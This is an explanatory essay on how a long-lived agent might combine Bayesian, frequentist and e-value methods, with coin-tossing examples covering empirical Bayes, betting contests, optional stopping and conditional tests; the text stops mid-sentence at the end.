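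a = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2,

which means that the records count for 100 tosses. If the next coin gives 17 heads in 25, the agent estimates its chance of heads as 0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.536. Over many such coins, this rule has a mean squared error of about 0.002, a fifth of the error of the observed share.

The weight doesn't have to be exact. When a is 0.2, the right side of the condition is 1.5, so the prior makes the agent less accurate on average only if the true variance between coins exceeds 0.015, six times the estimate. Neath and Langenfeld mention that later work by Samaniego and Neath found that prior information helps in the empirical Bayes setting no matter how diffuse it is.

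Frequentists have their own reason to accept the method. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that a formula that pulls all the estimates towards a common point has a lower total expected squared error than the measurements themselves, whatever the true quantities are. The theorem applies when estimating three or more quantities at once from normally distributed measurements with the same known variance.

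The records improve the estimates overall but make some of them worse. In the coin example, they hurt the estimate of any coin whose chance of heads is outside about 0.38 to 0.62. If the chances of heads are normally distributed, fewer than 2% of coins are that unusual, but they may be the ones that matter most. The records can also mislead the agent about all its coins if the next ones come from a different population, for example if the records are of tossed coins and the next coins are spun.

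### Capping the worst case

In 1952 Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise for an agent that has a prior but doesn't fully trust it. The agent sets a cap on worst-case mean squared error, then picks the rule with the lowest average error under its prior from those that stay within the cap. Statisticians call the chosen rule a restricted Bayes rule.

Suppose the agent with 200 coins in its records will toss the next coin 25 times, and considers only weighted averages of the observed share and a guess of 0.5.

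| Tosses the guess counts for | Average error, if the next coin resembles the earlier ones | Error for the least favourable coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| 6.25 | 0.0064 | 0.010 |
| 17 | 0.0040 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.160 |

The last row is the unrestricted empirical Bayes rule. Its error is largest for a coin that always lands the same way, whose chance of heads it would estimate as 0.6 or 0.4. If the agent caps the worst-case error at 0.01, it counts the guess as 6.25 tosses. That rule has the same worst-case error as the observed share and a third less error on ordinary coins. The lowest cap any rule can meet is about 0.0069, which the agent reaches by counting the guess as exactly five tosses.

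The agent can do better still with a rule that isn't a simple weighted average, such as one that follows its records when the result is ordinary and stays close to the observed share when the result is extreme. Under mild conditions, Hodges and Lehmann's solution is a Bayes rule for a prior that mixes the agent's own with a more pessimistic one. A Bayesian could therefore say that the agent only needed a more cautious prior. The cap is still easier to set, since most people can say how large an error they could tolerate but not how pessimistic a prior should be.

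### Learning a rule from simulated problems

An agent can also search for an accurate rule by trial and error. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, trained neural networks to carry out inferences. The procedure for estimating a quantity is as follows:

1. Draw a true value from a distribution that the designer chooses.
2. Simulate a data set from that value.
3. Let the network estimate the value from the data, and adjust the network to reduce its squared error.
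4. Repeat with many simulated problems, then apply the finished network to real data without further training.

The Bayesian posterior mean for the designer's distribution has the lowest possible average error, and the network can approach it without calculating a posterior or even a likelihood. Changing the score changes what the network learns. If it has to choose between models and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one, the best possible rule reports posterior probabilities.

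Suppose the designer simulates coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1. After 140 heads in 250 spins, a perfectly trained network would estimate the chance of heads as 141/252, or 0.56. Suppose instead that half of the simulated coins are exactly fair, the other half have evenly spread chances, and the network is trained to estimate the probability that a coin is fair. After the same spins, its estimate would be 68%, the same posterior that Bayes' rule gave for the Belgian coin.

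A network that treated every observation as a separate input could need to grow exponentially with the sample size. Li and Yang avoid this by processing each observation in the same way, averaging the results, then refining the estimate in repeated passes. The order of the observations doesn't affect the result, which suits coin flips and other data that an agent regards as exchangeable. They prove that, for models with a fixed number of unknowns, the network's size and the number of training problems need to grow no faster than a power of the sample size.

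Li and Yang also prove frequentist guarantees. In large samples and under suitable conditions, the learned estimates become practically the same as maximum likelihood estimates, the standard frequentist choice (for a coin, the observed share of heads). In small samples, they can be better. In the experiments, the networks had lower squared error than maximum likelihood in logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, and chose between models more accurately than the BIC, a standard criterion.

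These results make the choice between schools look less important, since one procedure has both a Bayesian target and frequentist guarantees. But a *trained* network's guarantee is an average over problems drawn from the designer's distribution, so it need not hold for every possible coin. That distribution, which is built into the simulator, serves as the prior. A lifelong agent could base the simulator on its records, which would amount to empirical Bayes for problems too complicated for a formula.

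### A betting contest

Kyburg and Teng looked for a difference in performance in short runs of data, where theory doesn't guarantee agreement. Their contest, published in 1999, used a coin with an unknown chance of heads. Before each toss, the computer drew a random price between $0 and $1 for a ticket that paid $1 on heads. Each player could buy a ticket, sell one, or decline.

The Bayesian player usually started from a uniform prior. It bought if the price was no higher than its probability of heads and sold otherwise. The other player computed a confidence interval for the chance of heads. It bought if the price was below the interval, sold if the price was above it, and declined if the price fell inside. Both had a limited number of bets. The Bayesian saved its bets for the last tosses, when it knew most, while the confidence-interval player bet whenever a price fell outside its interval.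 Kyburg and Teng ran each setting 100 times with each of five coins, whose chances of heads ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. With 20 tosses and 90% intervals, the average profits per allowed bet were:

| Bets allowed | Confidence-interval player | Bayesian player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.53 | $0.31 |
| 6 | $0.48 | $0.33 |
| 10 | $0.39 | $0.32 |
| 14 | $0.30 | $0.31 |
| 20 | $0.21 | $0.30 |

Kyburg and Teng took such results to suggest that accepting and rejecting statistical hypotheses has practical advantages over purely probabilistic methods. The table supports a simpler explanation: the confidence-interval player could wait for good prices. Even a player who *knew* each coin's chance of heads would average only $0.33 if it had to accept every price, so better beliefs can't explain a profit of $0.53.

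For example, suppose a fair coin has given 5 heads in 10 tosses. An exact 90% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.78, so the confidence-interval player bets only at prices below 22 cents or above 78. This player takes about 44% of the prices and makes an average of 39 cents per bet, or 17 cents per toss. The Bayesian bets at every price and makes 25 cents per toss. Declining bets therefore earns less overall, unless the player can make only a limited number of them.

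A Bayesian could also wait for better prices. With two bets and 20 tosses, someone who knew that the coin was fair and accepted only prices below 10 cents or above 90 would make about 43 cents per allowed bet. In the same setting, the confidence-interval player made 41 cents and the contest's Bayesian made 21. An expected-utility maximiser with two bets left would consider that betting now could mean missing a better bet later, but Kyburg and Teng's Bayesian ignored this. They acknowledged that it wasn't clear what the fairest procedure would be, and called for further work with a more refined Bayesian strategy.

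### The rematch

*A Battle in the Statistics Wars* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2021) repeated the contest on a larger scale. In each game, the players watched nine tosses and then bet on the tenth. They played 1,000 games with the same coin and remembered all earlier tosses. This was repeated 1,000 times for each of five coins, giving 5 million games for each version of each player. Every player faced the same tosses and prices. In a second series, the players saw only four tosses before each bet. There was no limit on the number of bets.

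The contest had four players. One was a Bayesian, and another used a confidence interval. A third, based on Williamson's hybrid, used the value in the interval closest to one half. The fourth, the benchmark, used the observed share of heads. The Bayesian had either a uniform prior or one of two extreme priors, equivalent to having already seen 99 heads or 99 tails. The table gives average profits over the first ten games, with a margin of error of about one cent. The first row is the expected profit of a player who knows the coin's probability of heads.

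| Player | Chance of heads 0.1 | Chance of heads 0.3 | Chance of heads 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the coin | $0.41 | $0.29 | $0.25 |
| Observed share | $0.41 | $0.29 | $0.25 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | $0.41 | $0.29 | $0.25 |
| Bayesian, as if after 99 tails | $0.41 | $0.25 | $0.14 |
| Bayesian, as if after 99 heads | $0.02 | $0.06 | $0.13 |
| 50% confidence interval | $0.40 | $0.29 | $0.24 |
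| 99% confidence interval | $0.37 | $0.24 | $0.21 |
| Williamson's hybrid, 50% interval | $0.40 | $0.29 | $0.25 |
| Williamson's hybrid, 99% interval | $0.36 | $0.27 | $0.26 |

The players did about equally well with a uniform prior or 50% intervals. The main failures came from a strong, wrong prior and, to a lesser extent, from demanding high confidence before acting on the data.

Radzvilas and colleagues also tried fining players for declining to bet. A fine of $1, the most any bet could lose, made everyone bet, but it had no systematic effect on the confidence-interval player's results compared with the benchmark. This surprised them, but it happened because the player chose between heads and tails at random when the price fell inside its interval, which earns nothing on average, just as declining without a fine does.

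They attributed the confidence-interval player's earlier victory to random error because Kyburg and Teng had run each setting only 100 times, but chance is an unlikely explanation. The 1999 averages for two bets rest on up to 1,000 bets per player, so chance would typically move them by less than two cents, but the gap was 22 cents. The limit on bets is a better explanation, because without it the confidence-interval player had no advantage in 1999 either.

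The paper's printed payoffs differ from Kyburg and Teng's. As printed, a winning bet on heads pays t, the ticket price, and a losing one costs t, while a bet on tails wins or loses 1 − t. If heads has probability p, the bet on heads is worth t(2p − 1) on average and the bet on tails is worth (1 − t)(1 − 2p). The better bet would depend only on whether heads is more likely than tails, so players who estimated the chance of heads at 0.55 and 0.95 would always bet alike. Most differences between methods would therefore not affect the contest's results.

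The results suggest that the payoffs were misprinted, not that the contest was faulty. Under the printed payoffs, no strategy could profit on average from a fair coin, but the players made about 25 cents. When the chance of heads was 0.1, the confidence-interval player bet on heads in nearly a tenth of the games. It would do this under the original rules, because heads is worth buying when the ticket costs less than 10 cents.

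Under the original payoffs, the contest measures squared error. A player who bets at every price makes the wrong choice only when the price falls between its estimate q and the true chance θ. A wrong bet at price t earns 2|θ − t| less on average than the right one. Summed over all prices between q and θ, the expected loss is exactly (q − θ)². For a fair coin, using the observed share as the estimate therefore costs a player about 2.8 cents per game after 9 tosses and a quarter of a cent after 99. The sensible methods could differ only slightly in this contest, so their near-tie is weak evidence that they are equally good at harder problems.

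Samaniego and Reneau's condition also explains why an extreme prior gave no detectable advantage even when it leaned the right way, a result that Radzvilas and colleagues found surprising. The prior equivalent to having seen 99 heads amounts to a guess of 0.99 with as much weight as 101 tosses. For a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, this prior improves on the observed share of heads only while the agent has seen fewer than about 15 tosses, and each player had seen 19 by the second game.

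In a 2023 follow-up, Radzvilas and colleagues kept the confidence intervals but compared nine rules for betting on them with a Bayesian who had a uniform prior. The three most successful rules matched the Bayesian when they used 50% intervals. All three led to the same bets, which were those of a player who took the chance of heads to be the midpoint of the interval. With 95% or 99% intervals, they did slightly worse than the Bayesian unless the coin was fair.

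Maximin, the rule that guards against the lowest expected payoff, was among the worst performers. It often declined to bet early on, when even a few tosses would have provided useful information. Radzvilas and colleagues point out that this makes "cautious" ambiguous, since a player that avoids every possible loss takes a large risk of doing worse than its rivals. They don't recommend 50% intervals for science, where journals' preference for significant results is a reason to demand more evidence. Their coins also never changed. If early tosses were misleading, or if declining to bet paid something, slower learners might do better.

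### Four teams, two data sets

Unlike the computer players, statisticians use judgement when they apply their methods. van Dongen, van Doorn and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Perspectives on Inference for Two Simple Statistical Scenarios*, asked four teams of statisticians to analyse the same two sets of real data. They were following up a claim from 1937, when the Bayesian Harold Jeffreys told Fisher in a letter that the two of them would disagree about a particular inference only "once in a blue moon".

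The first data set concerned cetirizine, an allergy drug. Birth defects occurred in 14 of 181 pregnancies (7.7%) in which the woman took it and in 97 of 1,685 (5.8%) in which she did not. The second data set compared stress with activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain, in 13 people with a history of post-traumatic stress disorder.

| Team | Cetirizine and birth defects | Stress and brain activity |
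|---|---|---|
| Lakens and Hennig (frequentist) | p = 0.37; a difference of 10 percentage points ruled out, but not one of 5 | p = 0.047, with no correction for other tests |
| Morey and Homer (frequentist) | p = 0.29; the odds of a defect could be up to 124% higher | Correlation anywhere from 0.01 to 0.85 |
| Gronau, van Doorn and Wagenmakers (Bayesian) | 1.8 to 1 for an increase | 3.9 to 1 for a positive correlation |
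| Gelman (Bayesian) | A difference of 2 points, with a standard error of 2 | A slope of 0.6, with a standard error of 0.4 |

All four teams judged both data sets inconclusive. The second is more revealing, because an agent that rejected every null hypothesis with a p-value below 5% would have announced a correlation. Lakens and Hennig didn't, because the original researchers had measured several things and might have got a p-value that low by chance. Morey and Homer doubted that anyone could check the test's assumptions with a sample of 13 people. The Bayes factor of 3.9 raises the probability of a correlation from 50% to only 80%.

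Background knowledge mattered as much as the method. Gelman expected most such drugs to change the rate of birth defects by less than one percentage point, and thought the cetirizine data would add little to that expectation. Lakens and Hennig needed to know how large a difference would matter to patients. A lifelong agent might find both kinds of information in its records, but it won't get either just by choosing between frequentist and Bayesian methods.

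Despite the agreement, the argument continued by e-mail. Wagenmakers maintained that frequentists learn from their results only by informally doing what Bayes' rule does, which he called "Bayes by stealth". Hennig replied that finding out that a model is compatible with the data is already informative. Lakens suspected that analysts within one school might differ from each other more than the schools do.

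van Dongen and colleagues treat the result as tentative support for Jeffreys's claim. It says little about accuracy, because nobody knows the true answers to the two questions. The organisers had also avoided data so clear that everyone would agree at once, and "inconclusive" is an easy verdict to share. Hennig wondered whether the teams would have differed more over data that made it harder to sit on the fence.

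## Methods that satisfy both standards

An agent could use a procedure that met both the Bayesian and the frequentist standard without deciding which standard is right. For estimation, restricted Bayes rules come close, because they combine a prior with a cap on the worst-case error. For testing, the main obstacle is optional stopping, because the two schools disagree about whether an agent's reason for stopping data collection affects how it should interpret its data.

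### Two plans, one sequence of tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads five times and then tails. The experimenter may have planned to toss it six times or to toss it until the first tail. *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!*, a LessWrong post, calculates the p-value for each plan. With six planned tosses, 14 of the 64 possible sequences have at least five tosses the same way, so the p-value is 0.22. With tossing until the first tail, the results at least as extreme are those that begin with five heads, so the p-value is 1/32, or 0.03. An agent that tests at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair under the second plan but not the first.

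The post's author found that the plan doesn't change a Bayesian's conclusion, after setting out to show that it should. If the chance of heads is f, this sequence has probability f⁵(1 − f) under either plan. A report of "one tail in six tosses" has six times that probability, but the 6 is the same for every f and cancels when the agent compares hypotheses. The likelihood principle generalises this: if two sets of data have proportional likelihoods for every hypothesis under consideration, they carry the same evidence about those hypotheses. Birnbaum's disputed proof was meant to establish this principle.

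P-values break the principle, sometimes in ways that seem absurd. In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) retell John Pratt's story of an engineer whose voltmeter reads only up to 10. None of her readings reaches 10, but her statistician has to recalculate the p-value because the meter would have cut off any reading above 10. Then she mentions a second meter that she would have used for high voltages, so the original p-value was correct. The next day she finds that the second meter was broken, and the statistician has to recalculate again.

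Frequentists have good reason to reply that ignoring the plan can greatly raise the false-alarm rate. In Patra and Jha's simulation, the first ten looks at the data raised the rate of a 5% test to 19.5%, and 100 looks raised it to 37.6%. More looks can push it arbitrarily close to 100%. If the first batch of tosses doesn't give a p-value below 5%, the agent can add a batch so large that the first hardly matters, which gives it another chance of about 5%, and it can repeat this until it succeeds.

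The stopping rule can change the false-positive rate of a test, as frequentists say, but it doesn't change the posterior, as Bayesians say. Suppose the agent has 500 fair coins and 500 with a 0.56 chance of heads, and tosses each until the Bayes factor for bias reaches 20. Every biased coin eventually reaches that threshold, and so do about 25 of the fair ones. Of these 525 coins, 4.8% are fair, which matches the posterior probability of fairness when the odds are 20 to 1 against it. The agent could ignore its stopping rule because its prior matched the actual mix of coins. If it instead tosses each coin until the p-value falls below 5%, all 500 fair coins eventually pass the test, so the 5% threshold no longer limits the false-positive rate.

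The first policy also wrongly rejected the fair-coin hypothesis for only about 5% of the fair coins, even though the agent checked the results after every toss. E-values guarantee a limit on this error rate however often the agent checks.

### Betting against a fair coin

An e-value is a number that is calculated from the data, is never negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is easiest to understand as a gambler's money. The agent starts with $1 and bets against the fair-coin hypothesis at odds that would be fair if that hypothesis were true. If it stakes 12% of its money on heads before every toss, a head multiplies its money by 1.12 and a tail by 0.88. Each toss multiplies the likelihood ratio between a 0.56 chance of heads and a fair coin by the same factor, so the agent's money always equals that ratio.

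With a fair coin, the two factors average 1, so the agent's expected money stays at $1 after any number of tosses. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of *ever* reaching 1/α dollars is at most α. With α = 0.05, if the agent had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, it could quit then and average more than $1, but no rule for quitting can make a fair game profitable. The agent can therefore reject fairness when it reaches $20 and wrongly reject at most 5% of fair coins, however often it checks the results and whenever it stops.

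Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, checked this by simulating 10,000 fair coins. They tossed each up to 500 times and bet as if the chance of heads were 0.65. The money reached $20 for 4.2% of the coins.

An agent that has no particular bias in mind can let the tosses guide its bets. Starting from a uniform prior, it gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), and each toss multiplies its money by twice the probability it gave to the result. For five heads and a tail, the game goes as follows:

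| Toss | Result | Probability given to that result | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 1/2 | $1.00 |
| 2 | Heads | 2/3 | $1.33 |
| 3 | Heads | 3/4 | $2.00 |
| 4 | Heads | 4/5 | $3.20 |
| 5 | Heads | 5/6 | $5.33 |
| 6 | Tails | 1/7 | $1.52 |

The result is $1.52 whichever plan the experimenter had, and it is also the Bayes factor for the uniform alternative against fairness. If the null hypothesis is a single value, any Bayes factor with a prior fixed in advance is an e-value. If a sequence has probability p under the null hypothesis and q under the alternative, the Bayes factor is q/p. Its expected value under the null hypothesis is the sum of p × q/p over all sequences, which equals the sum of q, or 1.

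For the Belgian euro, the Bayes factor of 2.1 to 1 for fairness means the gambler's $1 has shrunk to 48 cents. The agent can report this number even if it suspects the students stopped at 250 spins because they liked the result. To reject fairness at the 250th spin, the agent would need 152 heads, compared with 141 for the ordinary 5% test.

### Bets chosen afterwards

The best alternative in hindsight, a 0.56 chance of heads, would have turned $1 into $6.10. The $6.10 isn't an e-value, because the agent picked the bet after seeing the spins. For 250 spins of a fair coin, the best bet in hindsight turns $1 into about $20.50 on average. When Polson and colleagues fitted the alternative to the data in this way, with the same threshold of 20, they wrongly rejected 22.5% of fair coins.

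If two gamblers each stake their only $1 on the same coin toss, one on heads and the other on tails, one of them is sure to have $2 afterwards. Reporting whichever gambler did better therefore always makes the coin look biased. Reporting their average is legitimate because it is always $1. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even when the results depend on each other in unknown ways. An agent can therefore average its e-values when it has analysed the same spins by several methods, or has spun many coins on one doubtful machine.

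The agent could instead correct for hindsight by dividing 6.1 by 20.5, which gives about 0.30. This is an e-value if the agent had committed to exactly 250 spins. But the divisor depends on the number of spins (it is 2 for one spin and 2.5 for two), so no sequence of bets produces these corrected values, and the agent can no longer stop when it likes.

Some Bayesian priors also depend on when the experimenter plans to stop. Jeffreys proposed a formal rule for choosing a prior without relying on anyone's opinion. After five heads and a tail, his rule gives heads on the next toss a probability of 79% if the experimenter planned six tosses and 85% if the plan was to stop at the first tail. An agent that uses such priors therefore violates the likelihood principle too. If it doesn't know how many experiments will follow, it may not be able to specify its prior, as Chugg and colleagues point out.

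### Null hypotheses with several members

Bayes factors and e-values mostly stop agreeing when the null hypothesis covers more than one possibility. If the agent wants to test whether the Belgian coin favours heads, the null hypothesis is that the chance of heads is anywhere from 0 to one half. A natural Bayes factor compares belief spread evenly over that range with belief spread evenly from one half to 1. After 140 heads in 250 spins, it is about 33 to 1 in favour of a bias towards heads.

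This Bayes factor isn't an e-value, because an e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 for every chance of heads in the null hypothesis, including exactly one half, and the Bayes factor meets that condition only on average over the prior. With a fair coin, it rises above 20 at almost the same point as a one-sided p-value falls below 5%, so an agent that keeps checking is certain to reach 20 eventually. A Bayesian can reply that the prior gives exactly fair coins a probability of zero, but an agent that mostly meets very nearly fair coins should find this reply worrying.

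To get a valid e-value, the agent can compare the upper half of the range with the member of the null hypothesis closest to it, a chance of one half. For the euro, this gives just over 0.92 instead of 33. According to Chugg and colleagues, the agent can generally choose any prior for the alternative, but under mild conditions only one prior for the null hypothesis then makes the Bayes factor an e-value. Here that prior puts all its weight on one half, whatever the agent believes about coins. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that most clinical trials have null hypotheses with many members, for which most Bayes factors are not e-values.

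*E-values as statistical evidence* also compares the measures on 21 properties that statisticians and philosophers have asked of a measure of evidence. These are some that matter to a lifelong agent:

| Property | P-value | Bayes factor with a personal prior | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the rate of false alarms | Yes, under a fixed plan | Not in general | Yes |
| Keeps its meaning under optional stopping | No | Yes, but usually without an error rate | Yes, if the agent builds it up by successive bets |
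| Needs no explicit alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Means the same at every sample size | No | Yes | Yes |
| Favours the true hypothesis as data grow | No | Usually | For some choices of bet |
| Can combine results that may be dependent | Yes | Not in general | Yes |

### The price in power

Patra and Jha also ran their simulated trial of a reading app with an e-value. Over 100 looks at the data, it gave a false alarm in 2.2% of studies. When the app did help, the e-value had detected the benefit in 21% of studies by the time each group had 200 pupils, compared with 52% for an ordinary test planned for that size. By 1,000 pupils per group, the e-value's detection rate had risen to 92%.

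The same thing happens with coins. If the chance of heads is 0.56 and the agent bets on exactly that, it has roughly a 36% chance of reaching $20 within 250 spins, while the one-sided 5% test on 250 spins has a power of 58%. E-values do better if the agent doesn't have to stop at 250. Polson and colleagues show that the average number of observations needed is about ln(1/α) divided by the average growth in the logarithm of the agent's money. Here the growth is 0.56 × ln 1.12 + 0.44 × ln 0.88 = 0.0072 per spin, so the agent needs about 415 spins on average and eventually detects every such coin. A planned test needs about 430 spins to detect 80% of them. However, the agent will never reach $20 with most fair coins, so it needs another rule for giving up.

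One compromise, used in clinical trials, is to plan a few looks at the data and use a stricter threshold at each. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) cites Sokolova and Sokolov's comparison of methods for monitoring two-group trials, in which calibrated tests of this kind had the most power. E-values had moderately less power but also protected against false positives at unplanned looks.

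*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) explains why e-value tests lose power. It proves that they are formally equivalent to adaptive trial designs, in which researchers may change the rest of a trial after seeing the first part. Suppose the agent plans a one-sided 5% test on 250 spins, which rejects at 139 heads, and gets 60 heads in the first 100. A fair coin would produce the 79 more heads needed in the last 150 spins about 28.4% of the time. The agent may therefore drop its original plan and run any new experiment whose probability of a false rejection is at most 28.4%. In betting terms, a starting stake of $1 has grown to 0.284/0.05, or about $5.70.

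An agent that sticks to the plan will finish with either $20 or nothing, so an ordinary test is an all-or-nothing bet. The test has high power because it wastes no money on results that fall short of rejection or exceed what rejection requires, but an agent that loses has nothing left with which to continue. An agent that finishes with $12 can toss the coin some more next week. Brannath and Fischer conclude that a test can't both use up its whole error rate and leave the agent free to continue. A lifelong agent that often returns to old questions has more reason than most to accept lower power in exchange for this freedom.

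E-values also allow an agent to choose its threshold after seeing the data. In *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026) describe an epidemiologist who rejects at 1% if the p-value is 0.01 and at 5% if it is 0.05. If she would do this for any p-value up to 0.10, her real error rate is 10%. E-values let her limit her expected loss instead. Suppose a false rejection at level α causes a loss of 1/α, so that stricter claims bring a larger loss when they are wrong. If she rejects at level α only when the e-value is at least 1/α, her loss never exceeds the e-value, so her expected loss under the null hypothesis is at most 1. Bayesian methods also let her change the stakes, but they don't provide an error guarantee that holds without a prior.

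### Berger's conditional tests

The statistician James Berger, with Lawrence Brown and Robert Wolpert, kept the frequentist error rate but made it depend on how strong the result was. In the earlier example, a bent coin's chance of heads is either 25% or 75%. The null hypothesis is 25%, and the agent tosses the coin five times and rejects the null if it gets three or more heads. The type I error rate is 10.4%. With an ordinary test, the agent reports this rate whether it gets three heads or five, although five heads are much stronger evidence.

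Berger's test pairs each result that leads to rejection with an equally strong result that leads to acceptance. It then asks how often, within that pair, a coin for which the null hypothesis is true would give the misleading result:

| Result | Paired with | Frequencies in 1,024 runs if the chance of heads is 25% | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 2 heads | 90 and 270 | 25% |
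| 4 heads | 1 head | 15 and 405 | 3.6% |
| 5 heads | No heads | 1 and 243 | 0.4% |

An agent that started from even odds would get the same figures by Bayes' rule. Three heads favour the 75% coin by 3 to 1, so the null hypothesis keeps a probability of 25%, and five heads favour it by 243 to 1. Averaged over the pairs, the conditional rates again give 10.4%. The pairing is obvious here because the hypotheses are mirror images. *The E-Posterior* (2023) sets out a general construction for continuous data and describes the resulting error probabilities as "formally identical to Bayesian posteriors".

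*Bayesian Learning* (2021) summarises Berger's hope that three schools of statistics could accept such a test. Followers of Fisher would approve of conditioning on the strength of the evidence, followers of Neyman and Pearson would get real error rates, and Bayesians would get their Bayes factor.

The main weakness for a lifelong agent is that the reported error rate matches the posterior only if the prior odds are even. In the earlier stream where 1 coin in 100 was biased, a result favouring bias by 20 to 1 would have a reported error rate of 4.8%, but about 83% of the coins giving that result would be fair. A frequentist may also doubt that the agent should condition at all. *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017) describes a factory that has two measuring instruments of different precision and gains power by controlling only its overall error rate, as the agent did earlier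 with experiments of 250 and 1,000 spins.

Ritmeester (2026), in *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals*, converts a test into a Bayes factor more directly. An agent that learns only that a test rejected the null hypothesis should multiply its odds for the alternative by the test's power divided by its type I error rate. For the two-sided 5% test on 250 spins, with an alternative of 0.56, this is 0.48/0.05, or 9.6 to 1 for bias. If the test didn't reject, the factor is 0.52/0.95, or about 1.8 to 1 for fairness. This is useful to an agent that has kept its old verdicts but deleted the data, although the verdicts contain less information. The full record of the Belgian coin favours a 0.56 chance of heads over a fair coin by 6 to 1, while the verdict "not rejected" alone favours a fair coin.

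### Objections from both schools

In *Safe Testing*, Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) suggested that e-values might be "acceptable to adherents of all three schools". In *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, Bon and Robert (2024) praised the approach for letting an agent continue an experiment, but objected that when the agent multiplies the e-values from successive experiments, only the first e-value is a coherent Bayes factor.

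For example, suppose a coin gives three heads one day and three tails the next. An agent that starts each day with a uniform prior gets an e-value of 2 each day, and the product is 4. Analysing all six tosses together gives 0.46, which slightly favours a fair coin. Both results are valid e-values, because both methods give values that average 1 when the coin is fair. But an agent that reports 4 has discarded what it learned about the coin on the first day. It can avoid this by starting the second day with the first day's posterior.

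Bayesians can also object that an agent can't tell from an e-value alone what to believe. An agent that never bets keeps its $1, so a low e-value may mean that the agent bet too little rather than that the coin is fair. To turn a high e-value into a belief, the agent still needs prior odds, as it would with a p-value, and online control of the false discovery rate doesn't supply them.

Frequentists' obvious complaint is the loss of power, which is much worse when the agent bets badly. Polson and colleagues simulated a coin with a 0.55 chance of heads and bet as if the chance were 0.80. The money typically shrank by about 14% per toss and never reached $20 in 500 runs of 300 tosses, even though the coin was biased in the direction of the bet. The agent can reduce this risk by spreading its money over several possible biases, as the uniform prior does. It must still decide how to spread the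 money, and statisticians agree less about what makes a good e-value than about what makes a powerful test. This decision is much like choosing a prior, except that a poor choice makes the agent miss discoveries without raising its false-alarm rate.

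## How an agent can tell what kind of uncertainty it faces

To choose a method, an agent has to know what it is uncertain about. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness that more data won't remove, such as how the next toss of a fair coin will land. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce, such as uncertainty about a coin's chance of heads. Decision theorists use the term ambiguity for cases where the agent has too little information to settle on definite probabilities. These terms are too coarse for a lifelong agent, because its choice of method also depends on its records and on how the data reached it.

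| What the agent faces | Kind of uncertainty | What it can check | What that suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary coin | Aleatory | Whether its records cover coins like this one | Use the recorded frequency |
| A coin from a bag with a known mix | Aleatory and epistemic | Whether its records show how much coins differ | Use Bayes' rule with that mix as the prior |
| An oddly shaped coin | Epistemic, often with ambiguity | Whether the answer changes with the prior | Report an interval or toss more |
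| A process that may not behave like coin tosses | Epistemic, about the model itself | Whether the order of the results matters | Look for another model |
| Results that an interested party chose | Ambiguity | How that party chose them | Allow for the selection or collect new data |

### Physical coins

*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses by 48 people using 44 kinds of coin. Heads came up 175,421 times, or 50.01%, and the rate hardly differed between kinds of coin. An agent with these records doesn't need to test an ordinary coin before giving heads a probability of 50%. Even if the coin then lands heads in 8 of its first 10 tosses, the agent should move its estimate by well under a tenth of a percentage point.

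Physics helps explain why the coins were so alike. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Deborah Nolan argued in 2002 that people can load a die but can't bias a coin. A coin in the air turns around its centre of mass at a steady rate, so each face points up about half the time wherever the weight is, and extra weight on one side makes almost no difference if the tosser catches the coin. The argument doesn't cover bent coins or coins that spin on a table, and a practised cheat can make a coin wobble without turning over. If a caught coin lands heads 80 times in 100, the agent should therefore suspect the tosser or an error in the record before it suspects the coin.

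A more detailed physical model predicts a different bias. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery, who had filmed only 27 tosses, concluded that wobble makes a coin land on the side it started from about 51% of the time. Bartoš and colleagues found 50.8%. Counting heads can't reveal this bias if the starting side is random. But participants in the Bartoš study started each toss with whichever side had just landed up, so successive results matched slightly more than half the time. An agent that knew no physics but checked for such matches would need about 33,000 tosses for an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

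The same study has an example of an unknown chance from a known population. People differed in how often their coins landed on the starting side, with an estimated mean of 51.0% and a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Used as a prior for a new tosser, this distribution has the same weight as about 1,000 tosses. If the new tosser gets 60 same-side results in 100, the agent should estimate a chance of 51.8%, not 60%.

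Those figures depend on which tossers are included. Without the four most biased, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points, the prior carries the weight of about 4,800 tosses, and the estimate becomes 50.8%. The bias also shrank with practice, so records of experienced tossers are a poor guide to a beginner's bias, which is the reference-class problem again.

### When the answer depends on the prior

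An agent with no relevant population to base a prior on can try several priors and compare the answers. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the uniform prior from Radzvilas and colleagues' betting contest gives a 75% probability of heads on the next toss. Their extreme prior towards heads gives 97%, and the one towards tails gives 8%. After 8,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, all three give between 79% and 81%. If every reasonable prior leads to the same decision, the agent doesn't need the population. Otherwise, it should toss the coin more or use a confidence interval, which doesn't need a prior.

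As Kyburg complained, a probability of 50% can rest on no evidence or on a great deal. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes’s “Weight of Arguments”*, develops Kyburg's proposal to measure the amount of relevant evidence by the width of an interval:

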